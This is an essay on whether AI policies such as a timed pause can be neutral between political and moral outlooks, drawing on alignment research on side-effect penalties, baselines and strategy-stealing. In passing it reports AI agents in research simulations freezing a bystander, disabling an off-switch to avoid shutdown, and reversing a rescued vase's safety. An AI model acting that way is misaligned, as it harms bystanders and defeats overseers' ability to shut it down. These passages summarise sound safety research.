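If assistants have a political slant, a pause gives the current ones more time to influence people. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest inevitably lean left. He bases this on the meaning of those aims and on other people's research, and reports no experiment of his own.

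He bases his argument about harmlessness on developers' guidelines, which focus on preventing harm and treating people fairly, values he associates with liberals. The guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives give more weight. On honesty, he argues that a truthful model will follow the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that consensus more often. He concludes that researchers who treat the slant as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

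The measurements he cites are better evidence that the slant exists than that it is inevitable. Researchers have given models political questionnaires, questions from voting-advice websites and news articles to summarise, and have mostly found a mild to strong lean to the left. Motoki and colleagues had GPT-4 impersonate people from across the political spectrum, compared these answers with its ordinary ones, and found a bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. Fujimoto and Takemoto re-examined earlier results and found a smaller lean. Most relevant to his argument, Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that making models more truthful on factual questions increased their left-leaning bias.

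Hagendorff admits that many such studies use poor methods, and that a model's stance can change with the topic or the wording of a question. He still thinks so many papers reaching the same result must be right. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds if many of them share the same flaws. Much of the research also used GPT-4 or older models, which developers have since replaced several times.

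Even if models do lean to one side, that lean need not be inevitable. Developers chose to leave loyalty and authority out of their guidelines, and they could include them without telling a model to lie or cause harm. Hagendorff might reply that deferring to authority sometimes causes harm, but so does ignoring it, and a developer has to decide which harms count. Still, his argument shows that "harmless" is less neutral than it sounds. Caution about irreversible steps is also a rule about avoiding harm, so people who put avoiding harm first may like a cautious assistant more than others do.

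The studies he describes measured what models wrote, so they do not establish that users changed their views. If users did change them, the effect could counteract the advantage that established institutions have. The town's levy benefits churchgoers, for example, but an assistant that never treats anything as sacred might lead their children away from the church.

### Goals that are easy to specify

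An assistant can also favour an aim because it is easier to describe. Hubinger calls a method of pursuing goals value-neutral if giving it to people with different objectives would leave their shares of resources unchanged. He proposes measuring departures from neutrality by how widely those people's gains vary. He worries about an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want but is better at pursuing their easily specified values, which then win out over the rest.

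The reservoir party can tell the town's assistant exactly how many cubic metres of water it wants, while the group that wants the valley left empty can say only that it should feel wild. Suppose both groups start with equal influence and use the assistant to prepare for the final decision. If the assistant triples the reservoir party's influence and increases the other group's by half, the other group has more influence than before, but its share of the total falls from a half to a third.

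One reader asked Hubinger why people could not tell an AI to hold off on pursuing the values it understands until it understands the others too. This would be a status-quo policy for the AI's own skills, and it would protect the group with the vague aim by denying the reservoir party help that the AI could already give.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that people need not lose their share of influence to an AI with simpler goals. He supports it with a symmetry argument he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99 per cent of the influence.

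Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it, so that only those with the right sort of goal can use it. Several of the others concern differences between values:

- People need to stay alive and want to keep talking to each other, so an opponent can threaten them with a plague or manipulate them. An AI that only wants paperclips has neither weakness.
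- A small group that is willing to destroy the world can demand an equal share of it. The majority cannot copy this threat.
- Groups with explicit, simple values may find it easier to form coalitions.
- People spend resources on things other than long-term influence. If the humans in the example invest only a tenth of their resources in it and the AI invests everything, the AI's share rises from 1 per cent to about 9.

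This last failure penalises anyone who thinks a good life now matters as much as control of the distant future. Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to reason from. He adds that a majority can sometimes stop a minority instead of copying it. Wei Dai pointed out that people who keep their influence may still not get what they want if a good outcome requires some early decisions. That would be a serious problem for people who spend the time waiting.

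### When only one person has an assistant

The symmetry argument depends on every group having a comparable AI. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one person has an assistant and her neighbour does not. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each scored a point for reaching a goal square and then received a new goal.

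The researchers trained the assistant to serve only the user. One version maximised her effective empowerment, the measure behind Ellis and colleagues' coding assistants, and the other inferred her goal and helped her reach it. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted those in which the bystander lost empowerment.

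| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between objectives could easily be chance for the two weaker assistants, but it is too large to attribute to chance for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to remove it. The other assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

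This is some evidence for option preservation, since a powerful assistant that kept the user's options open harmed the bystander far less than one that pursued a goal. The option-preserving assistant still reduced her influence in over a quarter of the layouts, although nobody had trained it to harm her.

In one layout the bystander began behind a box in a corner. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never had a goal in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the researchers counted leaving it there as a loss. If they had compared the assistant with having no assistant, they would have found no loss, because the bystander would have been just as stuck.

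Yang and colleagues also tested a joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher proportion than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts are probably not comparable. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

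The experiment shows that helping one simulated agent can reduce another's influence. The agents differed only in their positions and goal squares, and the bystander never learned to respond, so the experiment can't show which moral or political outlooks would lose influence. If rich people are more likely to have good assistants, outlooks common among the rich would probably gain influence.

### When everyone has an assistant

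Equal access would not remove every imbalance. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether some values would put their holders at a disadvantage even if people had solved alignment. He distinguishes this from contests such as arms races, which leave everyone worse off. Both sides in an arms race would rather spend less, so both have a reason to agree on limits. Agreement is much harder with an opponent who values the contest itself.

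Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let a fleet reach the next one slightly sooner. A locust would burn it, while anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose, even making paperclips, would refuse. Carlsmith also mentions more familiar disadvantages. People may lose because they will not lie or steal, because they use up resources making sure that their successors share their values, or because they stop to reflect.

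A ban on permanent claims in space could hurt reflective governments if they alone obeyed it, because others would take the territory while they deliberated. If every government obeyed, the ban would remove the advantage of acting quickly. It would then help reflective outlooks and hurt expansionist ones, and no change in its design could avoid that effect, because the ban prevents rapid expansion.

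Carlsmith finds such limits frightening because the power to enforce them could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable constraint, at least on locust-like values. His argument concerns conditions nobody has observed, and it depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space warfare. One reader put the chance that they do at about 80 per cent and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is less confident about the physics. He also doubts that anyone can rank values by how competitive they are, since that depends on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

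## Choosing the baseline against which effects are measured

An effect is the difference between what happened and a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. People can therefore agree about what an assistant did and still disagree about its effect. For example, the assistant that left the bystander boxed into her corner reduced her influence only when compared with an assistant that moves at random.

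The demand that a policy affect all outlooks equally therefore means nothing until somebody names a baseline. Suppose the town council is reviewing the levy that gives the town's church 50,000 a year. Compared with the present, keeping the levy changes nothing and abolishing it costs the congregation 50,000 a year. But if the baseline is a town that never had a levy, abolishing it favours nobody, while keeping it gives the congregation 50,000 a year that the humanists don't get. A council that has promised equal effects can therefore justify either decision by choosing the baseline that suits it.

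### Uruguay and the warring states

Raz's best-known example of the problem, which Iwasa quotes, concerns a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no trade or other ties with either country, though it could have established them with both. Suppose it could supply fuel, which is useful to both armies but scarce in Somalia and plentiful in Ethiopia. If sending nothing hinders Somalia, Uruguay has to start shipping fuel to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, a country breaks its neutrality if it begins sending militarily useful goods to one side during a war.

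The two verdicts come from different baselines. Sending nothing treats both sides alike compared with the trade that existed before the war, but it leaves Somalia worse off and Ethiopia much as it was compared with the trade that Uruguay could easily have had. Iwasa also quotes Raz's general argument that there are always rival baselines that lead to conflicting judgments, and "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". He concludes that nobody can know which action is neutral.

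Baselines conflict, but the claim that nothing favours one over another is much stronger. Uruguay's trade before the war is a good baseline for measuring its neutrality because both armies can observe that trade. Neither has to guess what Uruguay might have done, and neither gains a pretext to draw it into the war. Someone who cared about a fair fight would have a reason to choose a different baseline. So there can be rational grounds for choosing a baseline, but they depend on why people want neutrality.

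Sadurski proposed rational expectations as a general baseline. Both countries go to war with such expectations about their military resources, including which foreign allies and suppliers they can count on. Somalia had no reason to count on Uruguay, so Uruguay does not hinder it by sending nothing. Iwasa replies that people in the same circumstances can have different rational expectations because they start from different assumptions.

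Sadurski's test works reasonably well for old, familiar practices such as foreign trade, but less well for AI. When a government announces a timed pause, one patient may have been expecting a cure within three years, while her neighbour expected none for decades. Both may have read the same forecasts but trusted different ones. The pause disappoints only her, and by this test it hinders her only if the government accepts her forecast. Governments also shape expectations. If a government announced restrictions on AI five years ahead, few people would rationally expect anything else by the time they began, so by this test the restrictions would hinder hardly anyone.

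### Existing distributions as a starting point

People can also reasonably expect an injustice to continue. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised courts for treating the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as a neutral starting point. He discussed *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law limiting bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. Sunstein argued that the judges took the bargains workers and employers made under ordinary property and contract law as a natural baseline. They therefore saw a law that changed those bargains as partisan interference, and leaving the bargains alone as doing nothing.

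Governments make and enforce property and contract law. A baker accepts long hours partly because the law protects his employer's ownership of the bakery, so a court that preserves the result is making a choice. The Supreme Court accepted a similar point in 1928, in *Miller v. Schoene*. Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down ornamental cedars that carried a fungus deadly to nearby apple orchards. The Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would also have been a choice.

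In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), Sunstein called the mistake "status quo neutrality". He wanted officials to give reasons for their baseline, and he allowed that an existing distribution might sometimes be defensible. He did not conclude that neutrality was impossible.

His criticism applies to a ban on permanent claims in space. The ban looks like mere restraint if the baseline is a solar system that nobody owns. But some countries already have rockets, launch sites and trained crews when the ban begins. An analyst who uses a baseline that takes those advantages as given will not count them as favouring anyone, even if these countries extend their lead in the interim through the temporary expeditions that the ban allows.

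Using the present as a baseline still has some advantages. People can observe it, whereas they have to argue about what would have happened without a policy or what a just distribution would look like. Many people have also made plans that depend on it. But people who like the way things are more naturally want to protect established plans, so this second reason is not equally persuasive to everybody.

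### Penalties for changing the world

AI researchers faced the same problem when they tried to stop robots from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so several groups gave the robot a general penalty for changing its surroundings. They then had to decide which situation to measure the change from.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It discourages an AI from changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, besides the task it has. Averaged over *n* such goals, the penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

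(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The letter *i* labels the goals from 1 to *n*, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect under goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars turn losses into positive numbers, so gains and losses both raise the penalty.

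Suppose the town's assistant has three goals, one each for a reservoir, houses and a meadow, and could reach a score of 80 on each if it does nothing now. Opening the sluices would raise the score it could reach on the reservoir goal to 100 and cut the other two to zero. The changes are 20, 80 and 80, so the penalty, which is their average, is 60.

Turner and colleagues write the penalty as a sum rather than an average. They divide it by a scaling term, which by default is the AI's total ability to pursue the goals if it does nothing. They multiply the result by a number λ, which sets how cautious the AI should be, and subtract the product from the task reward.

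Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an AI facing shutdown could disable its off-switch to keep all its goals attainable. Compared with doing nothing and being switched off, disabling the switch is a gain on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

The other goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This is encouraging for engineers who cannot say what people value, but the penalty still doesn't measure neutrality between people. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the method protects the AI's own options. An assistant could preserve its ability to build either a reservoir or houses while one group of residents lost all its influence.

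### Three baselines tested in gridworlds

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it, and compared three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as it was when the AI started running. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since then. The *stepwise inaction* baseline, adapted from Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

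They tested these in gridworlds, simulations on a small board of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The AI is rewarded for reaching a goal square and has no reason to touch the food. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the AI is rewarded for lifting it off.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
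|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away from the diner | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Usually saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

These results are for penalties on changes in what the AI could later reach or achieve. With the starting state as the baseline, an eaten dish counts as a permanent loss, so the AI prevents the meal. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the AI had not acted, and in that case the vase on the belt would have broken. The AI is therefore penalised for as long as the vase stays intact, so it collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break. Some versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because lifting a vase off a belt is easy to undo.

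Turner and colleagues found much the same in five gridworlds of their own. Their full method, which uses the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests. The version with the inaction baseline failed only the vase test. The version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet that was already on its way to someone and also disabled an off-switch. These gridworlds were meant to isolate the incentives that each baseline creates, and they provide little evidence of how a present-day assistant would behave.

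The incentives are still instructive because people who want to hold the status quo could mean any of the three baselines. An assistant that tried to keep the town as it was on the first day of a pause might obstruct residents who were leaving the church, since their departure changes the town. An assistant that measured from a world without AI would treat every patient it had helped to cure as a departure from the baseline. An assistant that compared each action only with doing nothing at that moment would count the church levy as 50,000 this year and 50,000 next year, but would never count the congregation's total gain of 500,000.

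### What researchers did next

The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* with an AI that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the AI once, for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the AI has no incentive to prevent it. They recommended returning to a baseline of what would have happened had the AI done nothing from the beginning.

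They tested this with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Without a baseline, the AI took the sushi from the diner in every episode. It never did so once they used a baseline to remove the reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They described the baseline as what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. Its purpose is to filter out bad outcomes that the AI did not cause. They left how to choose a default to later work.

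Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the field still needed a new baseline. Doing nothing is disastrous for an AI driving a car on a motorway, so it can't serve as the safe comparison there. No existing baseline allowed an AI to undo the right things, such as by closing a door it had opened, while discouraging it from undoing the point of its task, such as by breaking a vase it had rescued.

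They also doubted that a good baseline would be enough. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases beyond what an idle plant would release. It will prefer a reaction that makes a little toxic waste to one that makes a lot of oxygen. To prevent this, somebody has to tell it which changes are bad, which requires the value judgments that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

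Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also use a default, but theirs starts from the present. They define *baseline value* as the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI and events continued from today. Any outcome with a lower value is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase causes a detrimental outcome but not a catastrophe, so they measure how bad an outcome is by how far its value falls from the baseline towards *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

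The definition uses today's world as its baseline because past human activity has already improved it, and a catastrophic AI would undo the improvement. This makes sense for a definition based on a single designer's preferences. A policy for a divided society must account for several sets of preferences, and the activity that improved the world for one group may have made it worse for another. Sunstein's objection would then apply, because a baseline that looks like common progress may include one group's victory over the rest.

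### Hubinger's measure of neutrality

In 2019, Hubinger adapted the mathematics of attainable utility preservation to measure how widely the gains from a method of pursuing goals vary. He proposed calculating

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y }.

Y is a set of objectives, and *y* is any one of them. The method *f* takes an objective *y* and produces a policy, f(y), for pursuing it. V_y is the future value that someone with objective *y* can expect from a policy, with later value counting for less, and "no-op" is a policy of doing nothing. The difference inside the braces is what someone with objective *y* gains from having the method. "Stdev" is the standard deviation, which measures how far these gains typically lie from their average. A result of zero means that the gain is the same for every objective. Despite the name, a higher number means less neutrality.

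Turner and colleagues' penalty measures the average size of the changes, while Hubinger's formula measures how much the changes differ from one another. Hubinger also removed the vertical bars after Alex Turner pointed out that they did not belong there.

Hubinger's formula assigns each objective its own policy, which suits an assistant that many people use for different ends. A timed pause, however, is a single policy that everybody lives under. To measure its spread, one can replace f(y) with the pause and "no-op" with a chosen baseline. A baseline must be chosen because Hubinger says only that no-op is some null policy, and it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a government that already regulates the economy.

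### Four outlooks and three policies

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose there are four outlooks. People who favor *continuity* want society to stay much as it is, those who favor *reform* want to change its institutions, and those who favor *expansion* want to settle space. The *undecided* want time to make up their minds. Each outlook has a score from 0 to 100 for how well its followers can expect to do by their own standards.

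| | Continuity | Reform | Expansion | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Hold the status quo | 70 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Install continuity's values | 95 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| No restriction | 25 | 55 | 75 | 30 |

A policy that preserves the status quo still changes people's positions relative to the present. Those who favor continuity gain security and the undecided gain time, while those who favor reform or expansion lose opportunities, for the reasons described in the previous section.

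Measured from the present state, holding changes the four outlooks' scores by +10, −10, −10 and +10. The average change is zero and each outlook's change differs from it by 10, so the spread is 10. If the formula still used absolute values, all four changes would be 10 and the spread would be zero, so a policy that helps two outlooks at the expense of two others would count as perfectly neutral.

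Measured from no restriction, holding changes the scores by +45, −15, −35 and +40. The average is 8.75, and the spread is 34.5. The same calculation for the other policies gives these results:

| Policy | Spread from the present state | Spread from no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the status quo | 10 | 34.5 |
| Install continuity's values | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| No restriction | 24.8 | 0 |

Holding has a smaller spread than installing continuity's values on both baselines. Compared with leaving AI unrestricted, holding appears more than twice as neutral when effects are measured from the present, but less neutral when they are measured from an unrestricted world.

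The zero in the table is automatic, because any policy has a spread of zero when measured from itself. Supporters of holding could get the same score by using their own policy as the baseline. No restriction would then have a spread of 34.5, and installing continuity's values would have a spread of only 25.8. From that baseline, permanently imposing one outlook on everybody counts as more neutral than imposing nothing, because it harms the other three outlooks by fairly similar amounts.

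Sunstein's criticism applies to the present-state column. Continuity and the undecided start 10 points above the others, and measuring from the present takes this lead as given. If the baseline instead gives every outlook the same score, the spread is 15 for holding, 35.1 for installing continuity's values and 20.1 for no restriction. Holding still has the smallest spread, but by a narrower margin, because the measure now includes continuity's initial lead.

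The no-restriction column has a different weakness because it depends on a forecast. A person who expects unrestricted AI to kill everyone would replace 25, 55, 75 and 30 with four zeros. Holding would then have a spread of 15 instead of 34.5. So two people who agree on the formula, the baseline and what holding would do may still disagree about how neutral the policy is, because they disagree about the danger of AI.

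Each baseline is suited to a reasonable question. The present state is the right one for a resident who wants to know whether she will be better or worse off than she is now. A government that wants to know what difference its decision makes needs to compare the policy with what would happen without it, because keeping the present state is not an option. It could report both figures. If it reports only one, it should state its baseline before calculating the spread of effects, so that it can't choose the one that makes its policy look best.

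### Faults in the measure

Even with an agreed baseline, the spread can be misleading. Hubinger assumes that the values of different objectives are in comparable units, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose someone scores continuity out of 10 instead of 100 and leaves the other outlooks' scores unchanged. Measured from the present state, the spread for installing continuity's values falls from 31.5 to 18.2, while the spread for no restriction falls only to 19.7. The change in scale affects nobody's life, but it makes installing one outlook appear slightly more neutral than no restriction.

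One could rescale every outlook so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 100. This would treat the gap between the two as equally important to everyone, so a person with a mild preference for old buildings would count as much as a person whose religion governs her entire life. It would also require somebody to define the best possible outcome for people who want endless growth.

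Goals that nobody can achieve also distort the measure, as one of Hubinger's readers pointed out. The value of an objective such as having as many perpetual motion machines as possible stays the same under every policy. If such an objective were added to the four outlooks, a policy that raised each of the four by 30 points would have a spread of 12, while holding, which takes 10 points from two outlooks and gives 10 to the other two, would have a spread of about 8.9. Holding would therefore score better, even though it harms two outlooks and the other policy harms none.

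The reader suggested that some form of normalisation might solve this but did not know which. The obvious alternative is to remove unattainable goals from the set. This works for perpetual motion, but people disagree about whether humans will ever settle other galaxies, and leaving that goal out would ignore everyone who holds it.

The numbers are also hard to obtain. Hubinger lists several tasks for later research, including how to avoid estimating a policy's performance in situations that nobody can yet sample. He also wants to remove the need for a set Y that contains every value people care about. A council could ask residents to score the policies, but residents who knew how it would use the scores would have a reason to exaggerate.

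The most serious fault is that a policy can achieve a perfect score by harming everyone equally. If a policy takes 50 points from each outlook, the spread from the present state is zero. Extinction does nearly as well, since reducing the four scores from 60, 50, 50 and 60 to zero gives a spread of 5, half the spread for holding the status quo. Hubinger's formula behaves this way by design, because he wanted to test whether a method favours some objectives, not whether it is good.

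A council can guard against this by reporting the average change along with the spread. Measured from the present state, the average is zero for holding, −8.75 for no restriction, −18.75 for installing continuity's values and −55 for extinction. With both figures, the council can easily rule out extinction. It still has to judge how much unevenness to accept for a better average, and residents who expect to lose out will probably want it to accept less.

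## Whether uneven effects are a moral objection

Nearly every policy makes somebody worse off, so a resident who proves that a council's policy harms her more than it harms her neighbours hasn't yet proved that the council has wronged her. She also has to explain why her loss is unfair, and philosophers disagree about what that explanation must include.

### No social world without loss

Rawls rejected the charge of bias towards individualism, but he did not deny that a liberal society affects which outlooks survive. Any reasonable principles of justice limit what people may do, and the institutions based on them will encourage some ways of life, discourage others and sometimes exclude one altogether.

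Rawls thought this could happen in two ways. Some outlooks conflict directly with justice, such as one that requires the degradation of people of another race. Others are permissible but fail to attract followers in a free society, such as a religion that can survive only by controlling the government and suppressing its rivals. He thought it too optimistic to say that only unworthy ways of life disappear. He took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin the idea that there is no social world without loss, because valuable ways of living are too numerous and incompatible for any one set of institutions to accommodate them all.

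If every possible society has losers, the existence of losers can't show that a particular society is unjust. Rawls said that liberalism would be unjustly biased only if, for example, individualistic outlooks were so dominant that religious and communal associations could not flourish, and unjust conditions had caused this.

Rawls's example of an acceptable loss concerns a religious sect that wants to live apart from the modern world. He would let it do so but require its children to learn that they have constitutional rights and that leaving the faith is not a crime. He conceded that some of these children will adopt a liberal view of life in general. The state does not intend this, and he thought people might have to accept it, often with regret.

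### Does a pause meet Rawls's conditions?

This defence works only if the background institutions are just. In Rawls's theory, that means equal basic liberties, political influence that doesn't depend on wealth, fair equality of opportunity, and limits on economic inequality. He thought that even generous welfare states fell short, because they let a small class own most of the productive property and control much of political life. By that standard, few present-day governments could use his argument to dismiss complaints about a timed pause in AI development. If poor patients lose most from the pause because they were already in the worst health, part of their loss comes from an earlier injustice.

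That doesn't make the pause wrong, since a government that allowed AI development to continue would be acting under the same unjust conditions. But it gives those who lose from the pause a complaint that citizens of Rawls's ideal society would not have.

A pause can meet the condition about basic liberties more easily. If a government halts the training of the largest models, people can still worship, publish and campaign against the halt. The pause would fail this condition if it banned people from publishing arguments for ending it. Political influence is harder to equalise, because a large AI company can spend far more than a patients' association on lobbying over the terms of the pause.

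Rawls was also writing about institutions under which outlooks compete for followers over generations. An outlook that loses followers in one decade may regain them in the next, but a patient's death during a pause is permanent. Berlin's idea explains why no government can guarantee that every way of life will survive, but not why this patient should be harmed for everyone else's safety.

The fact that every society has losers does not excuse losses that a government could easily avoid. Suppose officials draft an AI pause so carelessly that hospitals must switch off an old diagnostic program that poses no danger. They cannot defend the harm on those grounds, because a better draft would have prevented it.

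How strictly Rawls's limits apply depends on what the policy regulates. He applied them to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Once those are settled, he thought, a legislature may spend public money to protect a wilderness simply because it is beautiful. A six-month halt in AI training might count as ordinary legislation, but a ban on permanent claims to almost everything in space could hardly count, because it would determine who can own most of the resources that anyone will ever use.

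### The father and the sports field

In a 2014 collection edited by Roberto Merrill and Daniel Weinstock, the philosopher Simon Clarke challenged the common view that neutrality concerns only a government's reasons. He argued that neutral justification is inadequate as a full account of liberal neutrality, and that some conception of neutral consequences is more plausible.

The objection to uneven effects is easy to sympathise with, because people want their government to be neutral largely so that they can live by their own outlook. If a congregation loses its chapel to a new road, its members can no longer worship there, whether the planners despised their faith or had never heard of it. But a government required to equalise effects would owe something to every outlook that declined for lack of interest. A more moderate view would treat uneven effects as one consideration among several,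 without requiring the government to remove them all.

Montefiore's example of a father who stays out of his children's quarrel, and so lets the stronger child win, seems to support counting consequences when judging neutrality. In the passage Iwasa quotes, Montefiore remarks that staying out may seem "a very odd form of neutrality" to the weaker child. Raz kept neutrality and fairness apart. In his view, the weaker child's complaint is about fairness, and redefining neutrality to cover it would only confuse the two ideas.

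Patten considers a similar objection to his own view. Someone who wants the state to make different outlooks equally successful could say that bystanders who let a bully win a fight can hardly call themselves impartial. Patten replies that, in his example of a field open to every team sport, few people think the local authority takes sides against cricket by failing to make it as successful as softball. He adds that people with their fair share of resources are responsible for adopting an outlook that is unpopular or hard to fulfil.

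Both intuitions seem right, and they are compatible. The stronger child wins by overpowering his brother, whereas the softball players take nothing from the cricketers, who are too few for a match. A policy that preserves the status quo can produce either kind of loss. If the town keeps collecting the church levy from humanists while it deliberates, the humanists are like the weaker child, because their money strengthens the other side. A club that hopes to settle Mars but can't attract members is more like the cricketers. So to judge an uneven effect, the council has to know how the gap arose as well as how large it is.

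### Lacrosse and the cost of a public good

Patten bases his account of fairness on some remarks by Rawls about taxes. Rawls thought that once the distribution of income and wealth is just, people should pay for optional public goods in proportion to the benefit they receive. Otherwise the state makes some citizens pay for things that only others want.

A local authority might use general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and have no plans to build anything comparable for other pastimes. A resident who prefers choral singing would lose money she could have spent on singing, even though, as supporters would point out, anyone may take up lacrosse. Patten says that the authority would be denying her a fair opportunity to pursue the aims she actually has.

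In his second example, the authority puts a special tax on lacrosse to help pay for schools. It sees an easy source of revenue because enthusiasts will play almost as much as before. Rawls's rule about optional goods doesn't explain what is wrong here, since schools are essential. Patten thinks the tax is unfair because it singles out an activity that has no essential connection with justice and makes its followers carry a burden that everyone should share. An income tax also leaves people with less money for their aims, but it doesn't target a particular aim.

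Patten extends the argument to governments that try to steer people towards better lives. Some people will usually remain unpersuaded, but they still pay for the policy, and their own way of life may become more expensive or less rewarding as others leave it. Arneson imagined a state that could subsidise opera out of a windfall, at no cost to taxpayers. Patten replies that even this might hurt devoted fans of musicals, if so many others switched to opera that musicals became more expensive and declined in quality.

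He argues that the state has a *pro tanto* reason to be neutral, meaning one that always carries some weight but can be outweighed, so such policies are not always wrong. The strength of this reason depends on how badly the policy damages people's fair opportunity to pursue their aims, how important the competing goal is, and whether the state can reach that goal another way. It is stronger when a policy affects religion, family, art or sexuality, where people find it especially hard to give up their commitments. A modest opera subsidy might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing, although it would still be slightly unfair.

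Like the lacrosse tax, a timed pause restricts a single activity for the sake of a public good. But a company that trains dangerous AI has a weaker complaint than the lacrosse players, because it creates the danger that the pause is meant to reduce, while they do nothing to create the need for schools. Patients waiting for a cure have a stronger complaint than the company, because they did not create the danger yet bear an unusually large part of the burden of protecting everybody from it. If the danger is serious and no milder measure would work, a government can still justify the pause to them, but Patten's argument gives it a reason to spread the burden.

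This depends on Patten's view that fairness concerns people's shares of resources and opportunities, not how successful their outlooks are. He admits that his defence of neutrality succeeds or fails with that view.

### Why a good policy should be neutral at all

Suppose a pause would make nearly everybody's life better. Critics of neutrality would ask why it should matter that some outlooks gain more than others.

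Raz doubted that governments should want to be neutral. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state has a duty to promote its subjects' good. In an interview that Iwasa quotes, Raz complained that political neutrality means ignoring highly relevant information, including how political action affects people's chances of a good and fulfilling life. A strictly neutral government could know that a pause would isolate old people and still disregard that when deciding.

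Raz also thought that a person is autonomous only if she has an adequate range of valuable options, and that the state may sometimes have to provide them. Patten answers that complex liberal societies already offer thousands of options without special support for the most valuable ones. Where poor people or minorities can't access these options, he says, the remedy is redistribution and an end to discrimination, both of which are compatible with neutrality. This answer is less reassuring for the distant future, because a company that acquired most of the solar system could deprive later generations of options that no redistribution within one country would restore.

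Arneson uses a more everyday example to argue against neutrality. He imagines a society in which friendship is declining by several measures. The government advertises the value of friendship, teaches about it in schools and pays for therapy for people who are unhappy about having few friends. This policy isn't neutral if some people think a hermit's life is better, but Arneson doesn't think it is a bad policy. Similarly, a government might slow the spread of AI companions because it believes that human friendship is better for people, and it could defend that belief openly.

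The philosopher George Sher notes in *The principle of neutrality* (2009) that neutrality is hard to evaluate until we know which agents it constrains, which political levels it applies to, and which ways of promoting the good it rules out. It therefore matters who imposes a pause. Patten thinks governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that does not apply to private individuals in the same way. If a small company halts its own research because its founder dislikes automation, its customers can complain about broken promises, but probably not about a lack of neutrality.

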